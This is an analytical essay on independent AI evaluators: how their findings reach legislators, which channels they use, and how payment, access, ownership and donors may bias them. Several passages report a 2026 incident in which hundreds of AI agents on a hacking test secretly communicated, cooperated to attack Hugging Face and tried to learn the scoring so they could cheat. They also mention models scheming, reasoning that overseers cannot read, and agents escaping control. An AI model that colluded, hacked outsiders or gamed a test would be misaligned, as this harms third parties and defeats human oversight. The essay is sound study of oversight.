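Researchers who test without permission take a legal risk. Raji and Buolamwini warn that auditors can breach a company's terms of service or the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Gender Shades kept this risk low by using the products as a paying customer would.

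Someone who tests a model for catastrophic risks may lose access to it halfway through the study. To learn whether the model will help break into a network, the tester has to ask it to. This looks much like an attack to the developer, who may close the account.

Developers could write a safe harbour for good-faith testing into their terms, or legislators could put one in law. To be useful, it would also have to protect researchers' accounts, because an evaluator whose account is closed can't finish the test, even if it faces no legal risk.

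A safe harbour would also need careful conditions, since AISI's agents acted against outsiders in July 2026 even though AISI meant well. It might cover only researchers who keep their tests contained and warn the developer before they publish. Even a generous safe harbour would cover only models that outsiders can reach, so it wouldn't have let METR study Anthropic's unreleased ones. People who hold the fifth view would still have reason to want one, because it would protect the only kind of evaluator that a company can't silence by ending a contract.

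### Insiders and campaigners

Evaluators can leave the campaigns to other groups. Animal welfare groups have divided the work for years. Compassion in World Farming cooperates closely with food companies, while The Humane League is willing to embarrass them. Lewis Bollard of Open Philanthropy, which funds many such groups, credits advocates with about 3,000 new corporate policies in ten years. He also reports that, of the companies whose deadline to give up eggs from caged hens had passed, 88% had kept their promise.

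In theory, the polite groups and the campaigners strengthen each other. A company that expects a public fight has more reason to accept a polite group's offer, and the campaigners need experts who can tell them what to demand. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because nobody can rerun the egg campaigns without one kind of group or the other to see what would have changed.

A former Humane League campaigner saw a bigger obstacle to copying the method in AI. The campaigner argued that a company usually gives in when the campaign looks more expensive than the concession. Switching to higher-welfare eggs adds a small, predictable cost, but an AI company that falls behind its rivals could lose almost everything. The reply was that competition also gives campaigners leverage, since even a short disruption would hurt a company in a close race.

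Campaigners can also ask for something less demanding than a pause. The Midas Project, which uses public advocacy to press AI companies on safety, aimed its first major campaign at Cognition, a start-up that builds coding agents. It asked Cognition to publish a safety policy based on evaluations. A demand like this needs both campaigners who can embarrass the company and auditors who know what a good evaluation policy contains.

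The same campaigner suggested a way to link the two roles. Companies prefer vague promises, and campaigners can't insist on a precise standard that doesn't exist yet. When animal groups wanted farms to use slower-growing chickens, scientists hadn't finished working out which breeds were best, so the groups got companies to promise to use whichever breeds a named certifier later approved. AI campaigners could similarly ask a developer to publish its results on whatever tests a trusted evaluator approves, and the evaluator wouldn't have to attend protests or endorse bills.

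This works only if people see the two groups as separate. A senator may stop trusting METR's numbers if he thinks it exists to supply PauseAI with arguments. Experiments on scientists who advocate give some idea of the size of that risk. The division of labor also requires evaluators to publish findings that outsiders can use. A campaigner can demand that OpenAI raise Sol's refusal rate to match the best models, but can't base a demand on a confidential report to Google.

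## Which channels carry findings to decision makers, and whether findings change decisions

All five views assume that a good finding that reaches an official or executive can change what they do. Testing this is hard because researchers have to give findings to some officials, withhold them from others and then find out what each group did, but economists have done it with Brazilian mayors.

### Experiments on officials

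*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments run with a nonpartisan association that trains and represents Brazil's municipal governments. In the first, 764 officials from 579 municipalities, most of them mayors, estimated how much an early childhood programme would raise children's test scores in their own town. The researchers then offered each official the result of one randomly chosen study of such a programme. To see it, officials could give up some of their lottery tickets for a trip to the United States, and on average they gave up tickets worth about $36.

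Officials who saw a result moved their estimates towards it, and moved further when the study was large, though about a quarter didn't change their estimates at all. The officials showed little sign of favouring results that confirmed what they already believed.

The second experiment measured what mayors did. Hjort and colleagues invited a random 881 of the 1,818 mayors at a convention to a 45-minute session on studies of tax reminder letters, which get more people to pay. About 38% of the invited mayors came. The economists surveyed the towns' officials 15 to 24 months later and found that 32% of towns whose mayors had not been invited were sending the letters. Attending the session raised the probability that a town sent them by 10 percentage points. Being invited raised it by about 4 points on average, because most invited mayors did not attend.

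This is stronger evidence than a survey of opinions because it concerns a real decision more than a year later. But reminder letters are about the easiest policy to adopt, since they cost little, a mayor can order them, and a third of towns already used them. The mayors also heard about them from an association they trusted. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a plain recommendation without evidence might have worked as well.

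When an evaluator brings a finding to a senator, there is usually no cheap remedy, and the companies involved can afford to fight an expensive one. An engineer at a developer is in a position more like the mayor's, because the developer can fix some flaws without new legislation. After METR and Redwood found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring system in the summer of 2026, OpenAI was able to patch them itself and said it had done so.

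Two American experiments measured weaker signs of influence. Max Crowley and colleagues (2021) paired researchers with congressional offices that work on child and family policy. Offices randomly assigned to the programme later introduced bills that drew more on research than those of other offices. But most bills die, and staff can add research to a bill after the member has settled its purpose. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed state legislators about AI and compared expert information with stories. Legislators engaged with the stories at least as readily as with the expert information, but opening a message is much weaker evidence of influence than voting for a bill.

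### How a finding travels

Evaluators can reach decision makers by several routes, which differ in audience, speed and control over wording. The examples in the table are from 2026.

| Channel | Main audience | Speed | Who controls the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's system card | Specialists, customers and reporters | Appears with the model | The developer, though METR had to approve its summary for Claude Opus 5.5 |
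| Evaluator's own report | Specialists and reporters | The day of release for GPT-5.6 Sol, and about six weeks after the Hugging Face attack | The evaluator, within limits the developer sets |
| Press | The public and officials' staff | The same day or the next | Reporters and editors |
| Private briefing | Legislators and their staff | Planned for three weeks after the Hugging Face report | The speaker, within any confidentiality agreement |
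| Testimony | Legislators, reporters and the public | Five weeks after the Hugging Face report | The witness, but legislators choose the questions |
| Someone else's speech or testimony | Whoever that person addresses | Often months later | The person who cites the finding |

The press is fast and reaches the most people, but it loses details. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) correctly reported the main point of METR's report, that hundreds of agents had taken part rather than one or two. But it also reported that they attacked Hugging Face for six days. In METR's timeline, the attack started on July 11 and wound down on July 12, so the newspaper probably counted the whole period in which the agents exchanged messages.

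Reporters can also say things that a contract prevents an evaluator from saying. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, covered OpenAI's account and the independent one on the day they came out, and promised readers a list of what OpenAI still hadn't disclosed.

An evaluator has no control over how others cite its work. In June 2026, Meserole (2026) testified to the House for the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, and cited a forecast that Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn had co-written in early 2025. The forecast predicted that the best score on a software engineering test would rise from about 60% to 87% in roughly a year, and the leading models came close. Meserole used this to argue that the latest models fit long-term trends and weren't a sudden jump. The forecast was accurate and he cited it fairly, but legislators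 heard it as a reason for calm, whereas Hobbhahn came to the Senate three months later to warn them.

Private briefings give an evaluator more time with fewer people. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reported plans for a bipartisan session on September 16 with Ajeya Cotra, one of the three Hugging Face investigators, Geoffrey Hinton, and the physicist Max Tegmark. In a private meeting, a senator can ask a basic question without looking ignorant on camera. But outsiders can't check what an evaluator told the senators or whether it made any difference.

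Much of a bill's wording also comes from private conversations. The blogger ethanelasky (2026), in *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, writes that people involved in drafting had described possible terms for licensed verifiers that could exclude METR, Apollo, Transluce or Goodfire. One would require verifiers to be for-profit companies. Nobody else seems to have confirmed this. If it's right, an evaluator that speaks only at public hearings could miss a clause that excludes it.

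### Hobbhahn before the Senate

On September 30, a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) lists METR president Chris Painter and Hobbhahn first among the witnesses. The chairman, Josh Hawley, said Sam Altman had declined an invitation.

Hobbhahn told the senators that researchers were already seeing models scheme and that models were improving faster than the tools for monitoring them. His main requests were independent evaluations throughout a model's development, stronger monitoring in training and use, and steps to ensure people can still read models' reasoning (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

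The most effective moment in the testimony came when Senator Ruben Gallego asked how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn answered. He explained that researchers studying an OpenAI model the year before had seen reasoning that was partly not in English and that they couldn't fully understand. He said nobody had a reliable fix. Specialists could have read about this long before, but its effect here depended on an interested senator and a witness who could answer briefly.

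Evaluators who testify still depend on developers for some of their evidence. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, Hobbhahn (2026) argues that capabilities are outpacing alignment. Part of his evidence is Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research, up from under 1% in February. Someone without access to Anthropic's records couldn't have produced or checked that estimate.

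*Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Painter asked for more public information about models' abilities, safeguards and incidents, and that several lawmakers backed him. The senators otherwise responded to the evidence differently. Hawley kept returning to product liability, under which a developer would pay for damage its agents cause. Gary Peters and Joni Ernst worried that China wouldn't slow down if America did. Richard Blumenthal attacked the White House Accord as unenforceable. The hearing ended with no agreement on what to do next.

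The senators also heard measurements and speculation at the same hearing. Painter gave METR's figures for the attack. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) described the attackers as a "Swarm" of about a thousand and warned that companies that automate AI research will have swarms hundreds of times larger. Kokotajlo may be right, but METR's investigation can't show it, and a busy senator might not remember which witness said what.

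### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate, and their researchers first arrived on July 29, eight days after the company announced the attack. Their seven questions were mostly about which agents were involved, how the agents cooperated, what their reasoning was and whether they hid anything. OpenAI limited the period under study to June 26 through July 13. The scope excluded how OpenAI ran its own investigation, what it planned to fix, earlier incidents in training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems.

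The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, and OpenAI had meant them to work separately. METR found that about 1,200 of them had worked out how to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

METR and Redwood sent OpenAI a private report that quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 of these quotations in the public version, for intellectual property reasons, so METR and Redwood paraphrased some of the others. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, Reuters reported. They said that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI influenced this report more than METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol,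 when METR said that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions or tone.

METR wrote that it knew its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident, and that this affected its judgement calls in drafting and redaction. It stood by its substantive claims. The report's figures are therefore a better guide than its tone to how worried the investigators were.

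In the same week, Cotra used stronger language on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, where she called the episode "an absolutely wild incident" and a warning shot that "might be the last one we get". She said these were her own opinions, not those of METR or her fellow investigators. An organisation can keep its report cautious this way while its staff speak more plainly, although a senator who reads both may not care about the distinction.

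### What the event did without the report

A sudden failure can act as a focusing event because officials and the public learn about it at about the same time, and people who already have a proposal can present it as the remedy. If the Hugging Face attack was a focusing event, officials should have begun reacting before METR published on August 26.

At a hearing the week after OpenAI announced the attack, Senator Maria Cantwell raised it and talked with a witness from Vanderbilt University about the need for strong federal testing, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. On July 27, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, called the attack a warning shot. It cited Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who soon became one of the investigators, on why companies can more easily keep an incident quiet when it harms nobody outside the company. Six House members also proposed the FRONTIER Act in July,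 but because bills take time to draft, they had probably done much of the work before the attack.

The biggest shift in Congress came in September, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the AI industry and accused his employer and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. METR's report doesn't seem to have prompted the shift. The Business Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* reports that the reaction to Coxon was broader than the reaction to earlier warnings from staff at the two companies, and included lawmakers who rarely join debates about AI.

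Zvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* describes attention to AI in Washington as growing faster after the Hugging Face attack and reaching a tipping point with Coxon's resignation. It quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that AI had gained as much importance to voters in one week as in the previous year. AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. Nate Soares, who campaigns against building superintelligence, had planned to meet one representative around then, but about six came and asked questions such as how much time was left.

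A personal accusation that spread quickly online apparently did more to secure access to decision makers than a long technical report. Still, Coxon was warning about AI escaping human control two months after hundreds of agents had done so, and people might have dismissed him more easily a year earlier.

### What the report added

One good reason to think the report mattered apart from the attack itself is that hardly anyone outside OpenAI and Hugging Face could see the attack. The public knew only what companies and investigators chose to tell them. Until late August, many people thought that one or two agents had broken into a company. They then learned from METR's report that hundreds of agents had cooperated, which is a different and more worrying problem because companies plan to run more and more agents at once.

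OpenAI described parts of the incident at a security conference in early August, before METR published its report. On the day METR's report came out, OpenAI also published its own technical report, which METR's investigation had informed. A legislator who learned the facts that week could have learned them from either organization, so METR can't claim all the credit for making them known.

On September 16, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups asked Senate leaders for mandatory, independent audits of AI models. They cited "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and whistleblowers' accounts, but did not mention METR. The word "multi-agent" is weak evidence that they had absorbed the main finding of METR's report. The September 30 hearing is a much clearer case of the report being used, since Painter presented the figures in person and senators used the attack as their central example.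 Even there, according to Liu, he told them that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents, while the figure in METR's report is tens of thousands.

Congress hadn't turned any of this into law by mid-November. Podcast host Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that large majorities in both chambers might support mandatory reporting of AI incidents to Congress, now that Democrats have won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats. Overriding a presidential veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so it would require many Republican votes.

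The AI Incident Reporting Act would give Painter part of what he asked for, but its sponsors probably introduced it before METR's report came out. It has a lower number than the FRONTIER Act, and the House generally numbers bills in the order they are introduced. If it passes, METR will have given legislators a better argument for something a few of them already wanted, which is real influence but much less than the order of the headlines suggests.

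The companies' promises are just as hard to attribute. OpenAI said after the attack that it would use more isolated test environments, put stronger controls on its agents and spend more on catching misbehaviour early. Its own agents had broken into another company, so it had good reasons to do all of this regardless of what METR wrote. METR and Redwood may have influenced the details through their private report and their conversations with nine OpenAI researchers, but outsiders can't see which changes came from them.

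### California's lawsuit

The attack has also led to lawsuits. On September 29 a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI, alleging that it broke California's law on computer access. The nonprofit wants a court to forbid OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit".

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought a much larger case on November 16. His office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he also alleges OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that its agents were getting out, while assuring the public that they were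 under constant oversight. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change how it works and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. No court has yet ruled on any of this.

Bonta's complaint puts the number of attacking agents at about 700, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). METR gave the same figure, but Bonta's office may have got it from OpenAI, which it had subpoenaed in October.

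METR's report helps Bonta less with his central claim, because he has to show that OpenAI's safeguards and public statements were at fault, and METR's seven questions were mostly about the agents. OpenAI's statement to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing is more useful to him. METR had documented 44 incidents of agents misbehaving across several developers, according to The Decoder. The two counts may use different definitions, but it would be unsurprising if a state that can issue subpoenas learned things that auditors invited by the developer don't.

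California can cite METR's findings as evidence of the harm, and OpenAI cites the same investigation as evidence that it has been open about that harm. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded to the lawsuit by listing what the company had done since the attack, including publishing "detailed technical and independent reports", according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

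The lawsuit could lead companies to see inviting investigators as risky, as METR had worried, but OpenAI hasn't reacted that way so far. Soon after Bonta sued, it announced agreements for embedded evaluations with METR and three other organisations. ITPro reports that OpenAI presented them as a way to deepen its earlier work with evaluators, including the Hugging Face investigation. Of the decisions that followed the attack, this one is the most directly linked to METR and Redwood's work. But OpenAI also cited its commitments under the White House Accord and was under heavy political pressure by then, so the investigation alone probably wouldn't have been enough.

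## Whether payment, funding and access bend an evaluator's findings

METR and Apollo need OpenAI's permission to work inside the company, and Accenture's evaluators at Anthropic also receive money from Anthropic. Readers can't easily tell whether this dependence has affected a report, because an honest report on a safe model and a lenient report on a dangerous one may look the same. To find out, someone would have to test the model again independently and compare the results, as economists have done with factory pollution in India.

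### Auditors and factories in Gujarat

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment they ran with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and boiler smoke, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

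The system already had two safeguards: an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for filing inaccurate reports. Even so, the plants, the auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees to carry out, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

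Duflo and colleagues studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, and randomly placed about half of them under new rules:

- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough for a real audit and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these "back-checks" but not when they would happen.
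- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Late in the second year, the same colleges made surprise visits to plants still under the old rules. Auditors at those plants had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass.

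In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. When the researchers compared each firm with itself, they found that it reported more truthfully at plants that couldn't choose or pay it, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people.

About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the others. The dirtiest plants improved most, and they also faced the harshest penalties, which the regulator reserved for readings far above the limit. The more honest audits would probably have achieved much less if nobody had punished bad results.

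Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that each change depended on the others. A plant could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checked the readings. Back-checks alone would do little if plants could still reward leniency by hiring the same auditor again. A randomly chosen auditor would still skip measurements if the fee didn't cover them. The researchers also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

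Some AI evaluation findings are harder to check than chimney measurements. Two competent engineers who measure emissions from the same chimney should get similar numbers. A refusal rate such as SecureBio's is almost as easy to check, because another team could send the same prompts to the same model. But two honest evaluators could disagree about whether a model schemes, and a back-check wouldn't show which of them had been too lenient.

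Credit ratings offer weaker evidence about judgements of that kind. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed most where the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. This was not a randomised experiment, so the pattern could have other causes, but it is what one would expect if clients' money influenced judgements as well as measurements.

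### What changed after Enron

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and overstating its profits. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work, including consulting. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) argues that Andersen ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. That is plausible, but a single case can't show how much of Andersen's failure came from consulting fees and how much from incompetence or from years of working closely with Enron.

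Enron supplied well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm could have afforded to lose it. But Enron mattered far more to the Houston office that ran the audit. Even a very large evaluator can have a team that depends on one client.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit body. Before then, American auditors had largely policed themselves, and one who went easy on a client risked little unless the fraud came to light. The PCAOB decides who may audit listed companies, inspects samples of auditors' work, and can fine or ban them. Listed companies fund most of it through a compulsory fee, so a company can't punish the board by withholding money. The act also stopped auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It made a committee of independent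 directors, instead of the managers, responsible for hiring auditors.

Companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Three former heads of the American stock market regulator testified in favour of making companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally altered the incentives of third-party auditors.

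The PCAOB's inspections resemble the Gujarat back-checks, but PCAOB inspectors mostly review an auditor's files, where they can see that the auditor skipped a step. The engineers in Gujarat measured the pollution again, so they could also catch a false reading in a file that looked complete.

### Fees and other business

Nobody seems to have tested AI evaluators with an experiment like the one in Gujarat. Journalists and critics have documented many conflicts of interest, but nobody has publicly shown that a conflict made an evaluator's finding wrong.

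The clearest conflict of interest is in Accenture's work at Anthropic, which Anthropic is paying for directly. Anthropic announced the deal on September 18 in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic explained that the work was urgent and said that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources.

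Each company also expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, though this shouldn't be read as Accenture's fee. Anthropic describes the money as building capacity in this area, while Accenture describes it more loosely as investment in AI safety. They don't seem to have said what Anthropic pays for the evaluations.

Accenture has about $70 billion in annual revenue and could easily survive without Anthropic. But Andersen's history is a reason to look at the team that does the work. Accenture says that Faculty, the unit in charge, already tests models for some of the world's leading AI developers. Faculty also has clients in government, defence and healthcare, but its model-testing work depends on being hired by a few companies like Anthropic.

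The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from evaluators, calls on evaluators to refuse any payment that depends on their findings. It doesn't object to flat fees. With a flat fee, a developer can't withhold money after a bad result, but it can still hire someone else next time. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist, asked in a CNBC interview what happens to an auditor after an unflattering report: "Is my business going to dry up?"

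More evaluators may soon have to ask that question, because commercial evaluation is growing. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced $40 million in new funding in August. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators that rely on developers for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff".

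The signatories also said that evaluators should have no other significant business with developers. Accenture does not appear to meet that condition. In December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to large companies, with training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff. A damning report on Claude's safety could make those customers harder to win. Anthropic presents Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI as a strength, and it probably does help with some tests. But Andersen also knew Enron's business well, and it also sold Enron services other than auditing.

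Faculty doesn't seem to have published any findings from inside Anthropic yet, so there are none to check for bias. Apollo could face the same problem if its planned safety products sell well, since developers such as OpenAI are obvious customers for them. There is no public sign that this has happened.

### Free access

METR takes no fees, but it says companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free "tokens", which are credits for running their models. It uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

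Free access for an evaluation isn't much of a problem, because someone has to cover the cost of running the model, and an evaluator that had to pay could run fewer tests. Fortune reports that under the European Union's Code of Practice, developers of the riskiest models should let external evaluators test those models for free. Credits for an evaluator's other research are closer to a donation, and METR would have to find the money elsewhere if the credits stopped.

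Permission to see unreleased models and internal records is probably worth more to METR than the credits. METR's website lists 22 risk assessments from March 2023 to September 2026 and marks the developer as a partner in 19 of them. The other three covered publicly downloadable models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. Every listed assessment of an American model therefore had the developer's cooperation.

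METR has admitted that worry about future invitations influenced how it drafted and redacted its Hugging Face report. This is the best evidence that its dependence on access affects what it writes. It shows that access can influence a report even without payment, though it isn't evidence that a finding was false.

Anthropic, by contrast, gave METR deeper access after METR criticised its risk report, which suggests that an evaluator can criticise a company without losing access. But Anthropic was under intense public pressure that autumn and might treat a critic differently under less pressure.

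Developers also decide which evaluators to invite. Experts have raised this as a concern about both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. This selection can bias the published record even if every evaluator is honest and refuses payment. Suppose ten evaluators differ in how strictly they judge the same evidence, and a developer invites the three mildest. Even if all three report what they believe, the public will get a more favorable picture than the ten would have given together.

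In October, developers discussed banning evaluators from working at two companies at once, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Such a ban could make evaluators more dependent on the developers they assess, because an evaluator limited to one developer at a time has much more to lose from a quarrel with it. Koivula and Tlaie list reliance on one company's contracts among the threats to independence.

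### Owners

An evaluator can also lose its independence when someone buys it. In early 2025 Scale AI announced that it would develop tests with the American AI Safety Institute. Developers could volunteer their models for Scale to test and decide whether to share the results with the institute. Scale said the government would help create the tests and "independent entities" would carry them out.

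Scale wasn't very independent even then, because its main business was preparing training data for AI developers. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. Summer Yue, the research director who had praised the agreement in Scale's announcement, also moved to Meta. Any other developer that accepted Scale's offer after that would be showing its model to a company nearly half owned by a competitor.

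Meta's stake gave Scale a reason to favour Meta's models or to judge other companies' models harshly, though nobody seems to have shown that Scale did either. If an agency checks who owns an evaluator only on the day it signs a contract, its information can be out of date within months.

Hugging Face could become a similar case. On September 3, 2026, Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion, subject to regulatory approval (Lilly, 2026, *It's Official*). Six weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it was in early discussions with Hugging Face about evaluation. Neither company seems to have said when those discussions began, so it isn't clear whether they began before Nvidia made its deal.

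Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. But Nvidia, which sells chips to Anthropic, said in November 2025 that it would invest up to $10 billion in the company. If both deals go ahead, Nvidia will own shares in Anthropic as Hugging Face's parent company, though Hugging Face itself won't. The signatories of the open letter ruled out evaluators that "frontier AI companies" own or govern, and it's debatable whether Nvidia is one. It mainly sells chips, but it says it contributes more open models and data to Hugging Face than anyone else.

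Nvidia has promised to keep Hugging Face open and neutral, but the details cover users' choice of chips, cloud services and software, not what Hugging Face may write about one of Nvidia's customers. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, had refused a $500 million investment from Nvidia the year before and has called concentration of power the biggest risk in AI. His views might protect an evaluation team for a while, but a future owner or manager could overrule them.

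### Epoch AI's undisclosed sponsor

In November 2024 Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25% of them. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch revealed only around then that OpenAI had paid for the test. OpenAI also had most of the problems and their solutions, though it had promised orally not to train on them. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known that OpenAI was involved.

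Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch. He said Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Epoch prepared a set of problems whose solutions it kept from OpenAI, and later published details of what OpenAI owned and could see.

In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3 and reported a score of about 10%, lower than OpenAI's own figure. Epoch was willing to publish this number even though it was awkward for its sponsor. The gap doesn't prove that anyone cheated, because OpenAI may have used a different version of the model, more computing power and a slightly different set of problems.

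OpenAI's access to the solutions was probably a bigger problem than its funding. A developer that has the answers can train on them, perhaps by accident, and its score will then be too high even if the evaluator marks every problem correctly. Nobody has shown that OpenAI did this. But most people who saw the 25% figure on the day of the announcement didn't know about the arrangement, so they couldn't take the possibility into account.

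### People who change jobs

Evaluators and developers recruit from the same small group of specialists. Koivula and Tlaie point out that people who leave an AI company often can't sell their shares for some time, so a former employee may have a financial interest in a company she now evaluates. They also worry about evaluators who later take jobs at the companies they assessed. They say research on financial auditing has found that incentives like these tend to push findings in management's favour.

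The known careers in AI evaluation don't show simple loyalty to a past or future employer. Beth Barnes openly criticised OpenAI while working there, then left and founded METR. Mikita Balesni moved from Apollo to OpenAI and believes he lost his job there because of his contact with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Evaluators who used to work at AI companies also know which records to ask for.

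These people made their disagreements public, so they may be unusual. A researcher who softens a paragraph because she hopes to join the company next year leaves no trace, and nobody seems to have measured how often AI evaluators do this.

### Shared donors and friends

An evaluator that refuses developers' money still needs other funders. The Straits Times reported that critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replied that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. That answers part of the criticism, but it doesn't address money from investors, and a donor who owns shares in Anthropic gains financially if the company does well.

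In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examines the twelve member organisations of the AI Evaluator Forum, which published the open letter calling for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. He argues that many of them belong to a network that grew on money from effective altruism, a movement whose donors have funded much of the work on whether AI could cause human extinction. The same people appear in several of the organisations. Rajiv Dattani, for example, sits on METR's board and was previously its chief operating officer and a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser and later worked for a philanthropic group.

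Bak-Coleman calls predictions of AI destroying humanity "crank claims", so he has his own view of what evaluators should be finding. The connections he lists are still real, but they show that these people know and fund one another, not that they got a result wrong.

The two criticisms also imply opposite biases. Donors with shares in Anthropic would have reason to want reassuring findings about the company, while donors who fear extinction might welcome alarming ones. METR has published both kinds, including a trial in which AI slowed programmers down and an assessment that found AI research at Anthropic speeding up.

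Donors could influence which questions evaluators ask more easily than the results they report. METR's first project was about models that copy themselves to new computers, and different donors might have paid for a study of chatbots that mislead pensioners. Repeating METR's tests wouldn't reveal this influence, because the results could all be correct.

Shared donors also weaken a safeguard that evaluators themselves recommend. The signatories of the open letter want each developer to embed several evaluators, who would tell the public where their conclusions differ. Agreement among these evaluators should give readers less confidence if they all rely on the same few donors and trained in the same places.

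### Which remedy removes which conflict

No single remedy deals with all of these problems, and the most popular proposals concentrate on money.

| Remedy | Conflict it reduces | Main conflict it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A pooled fund that developers pay into | One developer's control over an evaluator's income | Developers' collective influence over the fund, and control of access |
| Government funding | Dependence on developers' and donors' money | Pressure from politicians, and control of access |
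| Random assignment | The developer's power to choose a lenient evaluator | Shared donors and social ties |
| Cooling-off periods and bans on owning shares | Staff's personal interest in a developer's success | The organisation's own need for money and access |
| Bans on ownership and other business | Consulting income and pressure from a parent company | Evaluation fees and repeat contracts |
| Disclosure | None directly, though readers can allow for the conflict | All of them |
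| Repeat tests by someone else | Rewards for reporting a false measurement | The choice of questions, and differences in judgement |

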